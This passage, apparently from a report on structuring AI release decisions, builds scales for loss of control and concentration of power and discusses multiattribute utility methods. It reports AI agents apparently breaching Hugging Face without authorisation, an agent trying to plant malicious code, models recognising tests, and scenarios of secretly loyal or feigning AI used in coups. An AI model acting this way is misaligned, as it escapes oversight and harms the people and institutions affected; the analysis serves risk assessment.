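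| 1 | Some other AI system is out of control for more than a day. |
| 0 | No AI system is out of control for more than a day. |

The scale measures the extent of the loss by the essential services and number of countries affected, and its duration by limits of a day, a year and five years. For reversibility, level 4 requires that people have tried to regain control and failed, which observers can check without predicting the distant future.

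The part of the definition about losing an essential service covers what researchers call passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrate on active loss, where a system undermines the people overseeing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. Both should count for this attribute, because patients in a hospital that can't function without a faulty AI system are stuck with it whether the system resists being switched off or the staff have forgotten how to work without it.

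Passive loss of control is hard to observe because people rarely try to switch off something they depend on. Regular drills would help. If a hospital turned off its AI systems for a day each year and treated its patients safely, raters would know that it could still operate without AI for at least a day.

The Hugging Face breach belongs at level 1. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July and says that the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were therefore out of control for more than a day, but a company that hosts AI models is not an essential service. The definition measures loss of control from the first unauthorised act because people can't correct a system when they don't know what it is doing. A rater who measured from OpenAI's first attempt to intervene might have chosen level 0.

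An opinion article in The National Interest (2026) argues that human decisions caused the breach, including the decision to give the agents a tool that could reach the internet. The cause matters for assigning blame and preventing another breach, but it doesn't change the rating, because a system that escapes through an engineer's carelessness is as hard to stop as one that escapes through its own ingenuity.

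One weakness of the scale is that level 1 includes both a rogue AI system that survives for four years on home computers without affecting an essential service and one that engineers stop after two days. If the committee thinks the long-lived system matters mainly because it might later attack something important, forecasters can include the chance of such an attack within the five years in their probabilities for levels 2 to 4. Otherwise the committee should split level 1 in two.

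### Giving the levels utilities

The numbers 0 to 4 only rank the levels, so the step from 0 to 1 and the step from 3 to 4 may not be equally bad.

The graph by Stix and colleagues shows that distances on a scale can mean very little. They converted dollar losses into points on a logarithmic scale, with $550 trillion at 100 points. A loss of $1.4 billion gets 62 points and a loss of $30 billion gets 71, so the last 29 points cover everything from $30 billion to human extinction. They call these units arbitrary and don't treat them as utilities, but a committee in a hurry might mistake them for utilities.

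The committee can instead find utilities with gambles, as the traveller did for her holidays. Level 0 gets a utility of 1 and level 4 gets 0. Suppose one member finds level 3 as good as an 80 per cent chance of level 0 and a 20 per cent chance of level 4, so her utility for it is 0.8. She gives level 2 a utility of 0.98 and level 1 a utility of 0.999.

Suppose option A has a 40 per cent chance of level 1, option B has a 5 per cent chance of level 4, and both otherwise stay at level 0.

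| | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Her own utilities (1, 0.999, 0.98, 0.8, 0) | 0.9996 | 0.95 |

With equal steps, the option that might cause people to permanently lose control over AI looks better than the one that might lead to a few bad weeks.

Her utilities for levels 1 and 2 are close to 1 because other attributes already cover the deaths and economic damage from a short loss of control. For the same reason, members judging level 4 should imagine a world where people are alive and fed but can no longer change the systems that run their countries.

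### Two ways to lose power

A scale for concentration of power has to cover outcomes with very different causes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, but a leader no longer needs their consent if AI systems do their work.

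Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three sources of danger. A head of state could insist that military robots put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly make one generation of AI systems loyal to himself. Those systems would pass that loyalty on to the next generation, and so on, until an army bought systems that would act on his signal. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines.

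All of this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and the plans that rely on loyal machines also require governments or armies to hand over a great deal of work to them. The only evidence for secret loyalty comes from laboratory demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These demonstrations show that such a model is possible, but not that it would pass an army's inspections.

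Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society without anyone planning it, and without a hostile AI or any single dramatic advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible path, in which companies replace workers with AI until many people can no longer earn enough to live on, and no single company or decision is to blame.

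*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for ten years, voters and governments would have time to respond. But even a long pause would help little if nobody used it, because each company would still save money by replacing the next worker.

The arguments about coups and gradual disempowerment both start from the fact that powerful people currently need everyone else's work. After a coup, AI systems obey a small group, so the harm belongs on the scale for concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment may instead leave nobody in charge, because even company directors have to follow their AI systems' advice or lose to competitors that do. If nobody can change the systems any more, the harm belongs on the scale for the ability to correct them.

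To keep loss of control separate from concentration of power, raters should ask whether anyone can correct the AI system. A dictator's obedient robot army doesn't count as out of control, because the dictator can switch it off. One outcome could still score badly on both scales. Forethought describes a coup whose leaders rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power themselves. Scoring this outcome on both scales is not double counting, because people would first lose their protection against a tyrant and then lose control of the AI systems.

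Some cases fall between a coup and gradual disempowerment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own models internally, warns that a government could come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. The company might then gain power over the government without intending to.

### A scale for concentration of power

The scale covers only countries that had working courts and competitive elections on the date of the decision, because a release decision can't be blamed for rulers who were already unchecked. Raters again start at the top and stop at the first description that fits.

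| Level | What an observer would find in the five years after the decision |
|---|---|
| 4 | One person or group holds power over several countries by force or by ignoring elections, with the help of AI, and still holds it at the end. |
| 3 | A person or group takes or keeps control of a national government by force or by ignoring an election, with the help of AI. |
| 2 | An AI developer, or an official who uses AI, defies a final court ruling for more than a year, and nobody enforces it. |
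| 1 | For more than a year, three or fewer organisations have an AI system that independent testers consider able to shut down another country's essential services. |
| 0 | None of these happens. |

Level 1 records a capability but no wrongdoing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentration alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who claims it will must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. A committee member who cares only about the abuse of power could reasonably give level 1 the same utility as level 0, while one who thinks no three companies should ever have such a weapon would give it a lower utility.

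The scale's main gap is lawful but harmful changes. Forethought expects that AI could help leaders find legal weaknesses in a constitution. A president who used AI to pack the courts and redraw voting districts, without defying any ruling, could stay at level 0 for years. The committee could ask a panel of constitutional lawyers from several countries to rate such cases, but the panel would need its own written tests, or its members would disagree along political lines.

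### Market share, computing power and democracy indices

Using a proxy takes less work than writing a new scale, and some proxies already have years of data. Market share is probably the easiest to find, but it measures sales, and a company can get a great deal of power from systems it doesn't sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers companies that develop intelligence analysis and cyberweapons for internal use, with none of the checks that apply to a democratic state. Market share would understate the power of a developer with a tenth of the market and an unreleased model a year ahead of everyone else's, and it could overstate the power of a company that supplies 80 per cent of the world's customer-service chatbots but has very little political influence.

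A developer's share of the world's computing power is more informative, because it limits how many copies of an AI system the developer can run. But the company that owns the chips often rents them to someone else, so the analyst has to decide which of them holds the power. This measure also doesn't show whom the AI systems obey. Two governments with equally large data centres would get the same score even if one had put its systems under a legislature's supervision and the other had made them loyal to the president.

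A share measured today can also fail to show how quickly a lead may grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another. If output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much. If output instead doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, the leader has twice as much after one year, four times as much after two, and eight times as much after three.

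Democracy indices rate countries on factors such as fair elections, independent courts and a free press, so they come closest to the outcome people care about. But most appear only once a year and cover the year before, and they rate governments, not companies. A country whose army had unknowingly bought secretly loyal robots could get an excellent score the day before a coup. Scores also fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Raters can use an index as evidence that a country has reached level 3, but the committee should not use the index itself as the attribute.

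### Why limiting access can concentrate power

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release to limited groups and vetting of users among the ways to reduce risk. But each of these restrictions widens the gap between those who have the model and those who don't. If a developer gives a powerful hacking model to only three security firms, criminals can't use it, but neither can the smaller firms, universities and foreign governments that might notice what the three firms are doing with it.

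Delay can concentrate capability even more than selected release. The developer's staff still have the model during the six months, and outsiders may know very little about what they use it for.

The trade-off between misuse and concentration is less severe than it looks. Misuse depends mainly on the number of users and how well the developer vets them, while concentration depends on whether the users are independent enough to check one another. Suppose 1 in 10,000 organisations would misuse the model. The expected number of misusers is 0.0003 with three users, 0.006 with 60, and 100 with a million. Going from three users to 60 therefore adds very little misuse. It can greatly reduce concentration if the new users include competitors, regulators and universities in several countries, but not if they are 57 subsidiaries of the original three firms.

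Forethought likewise recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. Full release goes further by letting everyone use the model, but it may not spread power as widely as it seems to, because only a few organisations can afford to run a million copies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold the powerful to account.

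### Proxies for safety norms

Safety norms need a separate attribute only when they stand in for later harm that the forecasts leave out. Three obvious proxies for these norms are whether developers keep their commitments to pause, publish their tests, and admit outside evaluators. Events in 2026 show how some of these proxies can indicate stronger norms while others indicate weaker ones.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that when Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy also introduced regular risk reports and public plans for improving safety. The change would therefore have lowered a count of commitments to pause and raised a count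 of commitments to publish.

By late summer, developers were pausing training. Reuters reported that OpenAI, which had already paused training in August and September, had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

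These pauses are encouraging, but the number of pauses is a poor measure of safety norms. OpenAI's pauses followed breaches or worrying findings about its own systems. By that count, a company that paused after each of ten breaches would look better than a careful company that never needed to pause. A better measure is how often developers paused when their own rules required it. Dropping a written commitment can do harm even when nothing has gone wrong, because a norm is a shared expectation, and competitors now know that Anthropic may continue if they do.

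Published tests are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because a developer can publish fifty easy tests and withhold the one with an alarming result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a good published result may be poor evidence of how a model behaves in use. Withholding results is sometimes the responsible choice, because detailed findings on biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon.

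Technology companies promised more outside evaluation in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

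A committee should record what evaluators can do at each company. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the flaws they found. An evaluator who can inspect internal systems, confirm repairs and publish without the company's permission is far more useful than one who sees only what the company chooses to show, but a count of companies with evaluators would weight both equally.

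### How much one release can change

Even a good measure of safety norms would describe the whole industry, so the committee again needs a baseline to isolate the effect of its decision. Suppose forecasters expect developers to skip promised tests in two of the next ten major releases if this model stays private, and in three if the developer releases it early. Early release would then account for only one of the three.

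Altman's pledge is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's conduct can change another's, because he explicitly matched Amodei's offer. But he was responding to a public proposal, not a release. Both companies were also under pressure from their own incidents. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article, mentions an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. Nobody can say how much of OpenAI's promise was due to Amodei and how much to the breach of Hugging Face.

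A release is most likely to weaken safety norms if it breaks a public promise by the developer. It could strengthen them if, for instance, the developer finishes every test, lets outsiders check the results, and shows that this took only a few weeks. For an ordinary release that follows the developer's stated rules, forecasters probably can't distinguish the effects of the three options on safety norms. In that case, the committee should leave the attribute out and note why.

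### The objection that these scales are falsely precise

Someone could object that a utility of 0.98 for level 2 only looks like a measurement. The committee wrote the levels itself, the member answered a hypothetical question about something she has never experienced, and forecasters have no historical record for estimating the probabilities. The two decimal places may lead readers to trust the result more than an honest written description of the same worry.

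The usual reply is that leaving an outcome out gives it a weight of exactly zero, which is at least as precise as any other weight. Suppose full release would save 500 more lives than delay but would add a 2 per cent chance of level 4 on the scale for correcting AI systems. If the committee has no attribute for loss of control and the options are otherwise equal, full release ranks higher, and it would still rank higher if the added chance were 50 per cent. Hardly anyone believes that permanently losing control of AI doesn't matter, so even a rough weight is closer to what people think than zero.

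This reply assumes that the committee relies on the calculation alone. The committee could instead reject any option with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of level 4. Loss of control would then affect the decision without having a weight. But the committee would still need a clear description of level 4 and an estimate of its probability. It would also have to justify choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100, which again requires a judgement about how much benefit it would give up to avoid the risk.

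As with the index of energy sources, a dishonest analyst could choose utilities that make a particular option win. Publishing the committee members' answers makes this harder. Members can also give ranges instead of single numbers. If someone thinks the utility of level 3 lies between 0.6 and 0.95, the analyst can run the calculation with both values. If the same option wins both times, the imprecision doesn't affect the decision; otherwise, the members need to discuss that judgement further.

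## Combining the attributes into one utility

Once a committee has a utility for each attribute, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, it has to combine them into one number for the whole outcome, usually by taking a weighted sum. A weighted sum gives the right answer only if the committee's preferences meet certain conditions, and preferences about AI catastrophes often don't meet them.

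### Three kinds of independence

Two attributes are preference independent of the rest if the trade-off between them does not depend on the levels of the others. To test this, the analyst could ask a committee member how much economic damage she would accept to prevent 100 deaths, first in a world with full employment and then in one where millions of people are out of work. Deaths and economic damage pass the test if she gives the same answer both times, say $2 billion, and fail if mass unemployment makes her less willing to give up income.

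Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a failure of this kind at Woodward-Clyde, a US engineering consultancy. Its planners would give up more retained earnings to raise junior staff's pay if senior staff had just received large raises, because they cared about fairness between the groups.

An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's attitude to gambles on it stays the same whatever the levels of the others. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced this condition. Suppose a release has a 50% chance of raising world income by $1 trillion and a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged. The analyst asks each member what certain gain would be just as good, first assuming people can correct AI systems and then assuming they can't. A member passes this test if she answers $400 billion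 both times. If she answers $400 billion and then $250 billion, she fails because she is more cautious in the second case, even though she prefers more income to less in both.

Additive independence holds if a person cares only about the chances of each attribute's levels, not about which levels occur together. Peter Fishburn illustrates this with income over two years in a chapter of *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977). In one gamble, a person has equal chances of earning $10,000 in both years or $20,000 in both. In the other, she earns $10,000 in one year and $20,000 in the other, and a coin toss decides the order. Both gambles give her a 50 per cent chance of $20,000 in each year, so additive independence requires her to find them equally good. But some people prefer the second because it guarantees one good year. Fishburn cites a 1974 experiment in which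 most people violated the condition when they considered pairs of attributes such as career and salary.

Anyone who meets additive independence also meets the other two conditions, but not vice versa. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications cite only preference independence to justify adding up values, without mentioning the related assumptions about how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. A release decision also involves gambles, which preference independence does not cover.

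### The additive and multiplicative forms

If additive independence holds, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of the level on attribute i, and kᵢ is the weight on that attribute. The weights add up to 1.

The multiplicative form lets the value of one attribute depend on the levels of the others:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

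In both forms, kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and every other attribute at its worst. Committee members supply these constants by comparing outcomes and gambles. K then follows from the constants. When every attribute is at its best, u and all the uᵢ equal 1, so

1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ)

If the constants add up to less than 1, K is positive. If they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0. If they add up to exactly 1, K is zero and the additive form applies.

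The analyst doesn't have to test every combination of attributes. Keeney states a theorem that applies when there are at least three. The analyst picks one attribute, such as deaths, and checks that it is utility independent of the rest and that each pair made up of deaths and one other attribute is preference independent of the rest. If these conditions hold, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative. Six attributes require six checks, one for deaths alone and one for each of the five pairs. With only two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.

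### Prosperity and the ability to correct AI systems

With two attributes, the multiplicative form becomes

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂, where K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) ÷ (k₁k₂)

Suppose the attributes are prosperity and the ability to correct AI systems, and a member gives both the same constant. The table compares two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides whether people get the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. In the second, they always get the best level of one and the worst level of the other, and the coin toss decides which.

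| | Both constants 0.3 | Both constants 0.5 | Both constants 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4.44 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Expected utility of both best or both worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of one best and one worst | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A member with constants of 0.3 prefers the first gamble. For her, prosperity and the ability to correct AI systems are complements, because each is worth more when people also have the other. Raising prosperity from worst to best adds 0.3 to her utility if people can't correct AI systems and 0.7 if they can. She may think wealth means little to people who have no say in how AI systems run their lives.

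A member with constants of 0.6 prefers the second gamble. He treats prosperity and the ability to correct AI systems as substitutes, because having one partly makes up for lacking the other. Raising prosperity adds 0.6 to his utility if people can't correct AI systems, but only 0.4 if they can. He may think that a rich society could live comfortably with AI systems it can't change, and that a poor society in control of its AI could use it to become richer.

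Suppose that under one option, prosperity and control both depend on the same untested safety technique, so people will get both or neither. Under another option, a political decision will lead either to tightly restricted AI that does little for the economy or to productive AI that nobody can correct. If the chances are even in each case, the first member chooses the first option and the second member chooses the second, even though they agree on every probability.

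The two may also be imagining different lengths of time. Woodward-Clyde's planners treated their ten attributes as strong substitutes, with constants that added up to 4.505 and put K very close to −1. They reasoned that the firm could use high retained earnings to fix its other problems, but this depended on having time to recover. The best level of retained earnings, with everything else at its worst, had a utility of 0.75 when the attributes described a single year and 0.67 when they described averages over three years. Similarly, a rich society could pay to regain control of an AI system after a bad month, but if the loss is permanent, the money could not help in any later year.

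### Where adding up goes wrong

Suppose two options each carry a 10 per cent chance of permanent domination, in which a small group or a set of AI systems rules everyone else. Option A would make the world rich only if domination occurs. Option B would make it rich only in a different case, equally likely, in which people stay free. Most people would prefer B, but the additive form gives both options the same utility, however much weight it puts on freedom, because they have the same chance of domination and the same chance of prosperity.

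Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, makes a similar point about wealth and the air we breathe. With a simple weighted sum, a given loss of air always requires the same compensation in money, even though the amount needed depends on how much air the person has left. A curved utility for air would solve part of the problem, but the sum would still count extra money as a gain to someone with no air.

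Extinction produces stranger results, because some attributes reach their best level when nobody is alive. Suppose a committee gives a weight of 0.6 to deaths, 0.2 to economic output, 0.1 to job loss and 0.1 to concentration of power. After extinction, deaths and output are at their worst, but nobody is unemployed and nobody holds unchecked power, so the outcome has a utility of 0.2. Suppose instead that a catastrophe kills 90 per cent of people and leaves the survivors poor, without work and under a dictator. If utility falls linearly with deaths, this outcome has a utility of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which ranks it below extinction. Someone might hold that view, but the committee would have reached it only because extinction gets the best possible score on job loss and concentration of power.

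### Redefining attributes or using the multiplicative form

Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, recommends finding out why preferences depend on one another, then splitting or transforming the attributes to reduce the dependence. The planners at Woodward-Clyde considered splitting pay into separate attributes for senior and junior staff, but decided to keep a single attribute and consider fairness when they judged its levels. "Extra unemployment" reaches its best level if everyone dies, so a release committee could replace it with "people alive and in suitable work". The committee could also count income only where people are free to decide how to use it. The disadvantage is that members then make part of the trade-off when they define the attributes, and outsiders are less likely to notice it there.

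If redefining the attributes isn't enough, the multiplicative form allows prosperity to be worth less under domination. But it has only one K, which applies to every pair of attributes. It therefore can't represent the preferences of a member who thinks both that prosperity is worth more when people can correct AI systems, which requires a positive K, and that saving jobs is worth more when the economy is poor, which requires a negative K.

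The multilinear form is more general and has a separate constant for every pair of attributes, every group of three and so on. With six attributes, a committee would have to set 62 constants, compared with six for the multiplicative form. Few members could answer that many questions carefully.

Abbas also describes preferences under which an outcome has a utility of zero whenever any one attribute is at its worst. If the attributes are also utility independent, the utility of an outcome is the product of the separate utilities. This suits survival, because nothing else on the list can benefit people if everyone is dead, but it doesn't suit job loss, because most people would still find life worth something at the worst level of unemployment on the scale.

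### A separate branch for extinction and permanent outcomes

Extinction and permanent domination change the value of almost everything else, so it is usually better to take them out of the formula. The analyst first checks whether an outcome involves either of them. If so, the committee judges the outcome's utility directly, as a whole; otherwise, it combines the attributes as before. Abbas notes that when there are only a few outcomes, people can judge each one directly against a gamble between the best and the worst.

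Suppose a member considers extinction the worst possible outcome and gives it a utility of 0. The best ordinary outcome gets 1. The analyst asks her to imagine the worst ordinary outcome, and to say what gamble between the best ordinary outcome and extinction would be just as good. If she would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of extinction to escape the worst ordinary outcome, then that outcome has a utility of 0.9. Call this number w. An ordinary outcome with a combined utility of u on its attributes then has an overall utility of

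U = w + (1 − w)u

Suppose full release would have an expected u of 0.70 if extinction doesn't occur, compared with 0.65 for a six-month delay. Unlike delay, full release also adds some chance of extinction. The member's answer determines how large that chance can be before delay becomes better.

| Chance of extinction she would accept to escape the worst ordinary outcome | w | Added chance of extinction at which full release and delay tie |
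|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 1 in 34 |
| 10 per cent | 0.9 | 1 in 194 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.999 | 1 in 20,000 |

These results are very sensitive to a number that nobody can check against experience. This is the main objection to the method, and a serious one, but a weighted sum has the same problem in a less visible form. When the committee gave extinction a utility of 0.2, it also set how much extinction risk it would accept, but nobody asked its members whether they agreed with that level. With a separate branch, they can check the last column and decide whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 194. If they would not, they should reconsider their answers.

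Permanent domination needs its own branch because people are still alive and their circumstances still matter. A member might give it a utility of 0.20 if people are poor and 0.25 if they are rich, so prosperity adds something, but much less than in a free society. Level 4 on the scale for the ability to correct AI systems also belongs in a branch like this. The member has to consider what she expects to happen long after the five-year window closes, because no attribute measures it.

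Some people think that permanent domination by a cruel ruler would be worse than extinction. They should give domination a utility of 0 and extinction a higher one. A formula can exclude this view by accident. Abbas describes one that the decision analyst Ronald Howard used for medical choices involving "fates comparable to death". It multiplies a person's consumption by her health raised to a power, where health is 0 for instant, painless death and 1 for her current state. The formula correctly gives money no value after death. But it can't value any life below zero, the value it gives death, so it can't represent the preferences of a patient who would rather die than live in constant agony.

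The committee must place each outcome in only one branch. A direct judgement of extinction already includes everyone's death, so the analyst would count those deaths twice by also subtracting eight billion under the attribute for deaths. The committee must also decide which outcomes belong in the extinction branch. If only a few thousand people survive, statistics on output and employment mean almost as little as they do after extinction. The branch could therefore include any collapse from which recovery is very unlikely.

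Within the ordinary branch, adding the attributes' utilities may be reasonable again. Bacchus (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, studies conditional additive independence, under which some attributes meet the additive condition once others are fixed. A member who fails the coin-toss test for economic damage and job loss when domination is possible may pass it when the analyst tells her that people will survive and remain free.

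### Correlated outcomes

Deaths and economic damage often occur together, because an attack that shuts down hospitals can cause both. It's easy to conclude that a committee shouldn't add them up, but this confuses how likely the outcomes are to occur together with how much people value them. With two attributes, the expected utility under the additive form is

k₁ × (average of u₁) + k₂ × (average of u₂)

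and each average depends only on the chances for that attribute. Suppose one option has a 10 per cent chance of an attack that causes both deaths and damage. Another has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that causes the same deaths, and a separate 10 per cent chance of a fraud that causes the same damage. For a person who meets additive independence, the two options are equally good, so the correlation makes no difference. For a person who thinks deaths are worse in a damaged economy, it does matter, and forecasters have to estimate how often the two occur together.

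In another chapter of the collection by Bell and colleagues, Ward Edwards gives an example from housing permits on the California coast. Developments that serve more people usually cause more traffic, but a planner may dislike a given amount of traffic just as much whether the development serves many people or few.

Someone may still double count correlated attributes if she thinks of the whole attack when weighting deaths and again when weighting damage. Edwards recommends redefining closely correlated attributes, or at least checking that their combined weight is right.

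### When adding up is good enough

A weighted sum often ranks the options in nearly the right order, even for people whose preferences fail the test for additive independence. *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995) reports simulations in which replacing the full utility function with a simple sum changed the rankings very little, especially compared with the normal imprecision in people's answers. Getting the utility for each attribute right mattered far more than the method of combining them.

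Edwards accepted even more simplification. He argued that modest measurement error would swamp the effect of quite large departures from independence, and that a linear function would usually be adequate for each attribute too. But he used linear functions to rate options whose results the analyst treats as known. The consequences of a release decision are very uncertain, so the simulations are the better guide, and a committee should spend its time on the shape of each attribute's utility.

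Stewart (1996) ran further simulations in which an analyst left out criteria, confused them with one another or received inconsistent answers. Additive functions still recovered the ideal ranking well if these faults were moderate and the analyst took care over how the value of a further gain changes with the level already reached. But the simulated decision makers had additive preferences to begin with, so the study doesn't test how well additive functions work for people who value prosperity less under domination.

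Adding up often works partly because almost any smooth utility function is close to a sum over a short range. The two-attribute example shows this. With constants of 0.3, the coin-toss gambles have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.3 when each attribute can go from worst to best. The difference of 0.2 is 20 per cent of the distance between the best and worst outcomes. If the uᵢ vary only between 0.9 and 1, the expected utilities are 0.932 and 0.930, and the difference of 0.002 is about 1.5 per cent of the distance between the best and worst outcomes in that range.

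Most differences between full release, selected release and delay probably fall within such a range, so a committee can use a weighted sum for ordinary outcomes. Extinction and permanent domination fall outside it, so they need separate branches.

Edwards pointed out that adding up is also less reliable when attributes have strong negative correlations and the person's preferences aren't additive. These correlations arise because, after an analyst discards every option that is worse than another on all attributes, the remaining options tend to be good on one attribute and bad on another. The release options may well fit this pattern, since full release offers more prosperity but less safety than delay. A committee can check whether this matters by ranking the options with the additive form, and again with the multiplicative form and the constants its members gave. If the same option ranks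 first both times, the additive form is good enough for that decision.

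## Eliciting the trade-offs

The constants in a utility function have to come from the committee members. The analyst can't get them by asking each member how important safety is on a scale from 0 to 100, because that question doesn't state how much safety is at stake.

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job-seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who still wouldn't take a worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks, then worth about two dollars. Similarly, a committee member can sincerely say that safety matters more than income and still choose an option that causes one more expected death if it adds $50 billion to the world's income. She was probably thinking of thousands of deaths when she said that safety matters more. Another member who gave safety the same score may have been thinking of a few dozen.

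A usable question gives the worst and best levels of each attribute and asks how much moving from worst to best matters. The examples below use several methods to question the same imaginary member, so her answers should agree.

### Swing weighting

A swing is a move from an attribute's worst level to its best. The analyst asks the member to imagine an outcome with every attribute at its worst level and to choose the one she would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points. She then ranks the remaining swings in the same way and gives each one points in proportion to the first, so one that matters half as much gets 50. The analyst rescales the points so that the weights add up to 100.

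| Attribute | Worst level | Best level | Her points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Ability to correct AI systems | Level 3 | Level 0 | 60 | 24 |
| Economic damage | $100 billion | $0 | 50 | 20 |
| Job loss | 1 million person-years | 0 | 40 | 16 |

These ranges leave out extinction and permanent loss of control, which the committee judges in separate branches.

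To check the weights, the analyst works out the trade-offs they imply and asks the member whether she agrees with them. Here 10,000 deaths are worth 40 points and $100 billion of damage is worth 20, so if utility is linear on each attribute, one death is as bad as $20 million of damage. By the same arithmetic, a person-year of unemployment is as bad as $80,000 of damage. If she finds either figure absurd, she should change her points.

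Swing weights give only the ratios between the constants, and making them add up to 100 per cent assumes the additive form. One gamble can test that assumption. The member compares a guaranteed outcome, with no deaths and everything else at its worst, to a gamble between everything at its best and everything at its worst. If she finds the two equally good when the chance of the best outcome is 40 per cent, the same as her swing weight for deaths, the additive form fits. If she finds them equally good at 30 per cent, the constant for deaths is 0.3 and the four constants add up to 0.75, so she treats the attributes as complements and needs the multiplicative form.

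Her answer to the gamble may be too high, because people tend to overvalue sure outcomes. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) recommends avoiding sure outcomes in such questions. The analyst could replace the sure outcome with a second gamble and see whether the implied constant changes.

### Matching two outcomes

In matching, also called the trade-off procedure, the member adjusts one outcome until it is exactly as good as another. The first outcome has no economic damage and everything else at its worst level. The second has $100 billion of damage, and the analyst lowers its death toll from 10,000 until she finds the two equally good. Suppose she stops at 5,000. Under the additive form,

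weight on economic damage = weight on deaths × utility of 5,000 deaths

If each death counts equally, 5,000 deaths have a utility of 0.5 on this scale. Economic damage therefore gets half the weight of deaths, as it did in the swing weighting.

The analyst can check for preference independence by asking whether the member still finds the two outcomes equally good when job loss falls to zero in both. The ratios should also be consistent with each other. If damage has half the weight of deaths and job loss has 0.8 times the weight of damage, then job loss should have 0.4 times the weight of deaths when the member compares those two directly.

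The choice of attribute to adjust can affect the weights. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested this on 336 people in six European countries, who weighed an apartment's rent, commute and distance to a shopping centre. Each person made the comparisons twice, first with their most important attribute as the standard and then with their least important.

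| Attribute used as the standard | Weight on most important | Weight on middle | Weight on least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust too little. A person who lowers the rent from its worst level until the saving matches a shorter commute may stop too soon, which understates the commute's value to her. The average shift was modest, but one person's weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two procedures.

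Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of comparisons, which gave average weights of 0.581, 0.299 and 0.116. This result provides less evidence that combining works than it seems to, because combining two sets of answers will usually give something between them, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. But asking both ways does show how firm a member's answer is. If using deaths as the standard implies $15 million per death and using job loss implies $40 million, she doesn't have a precise trade-off to report.

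### Pricing attributes in money

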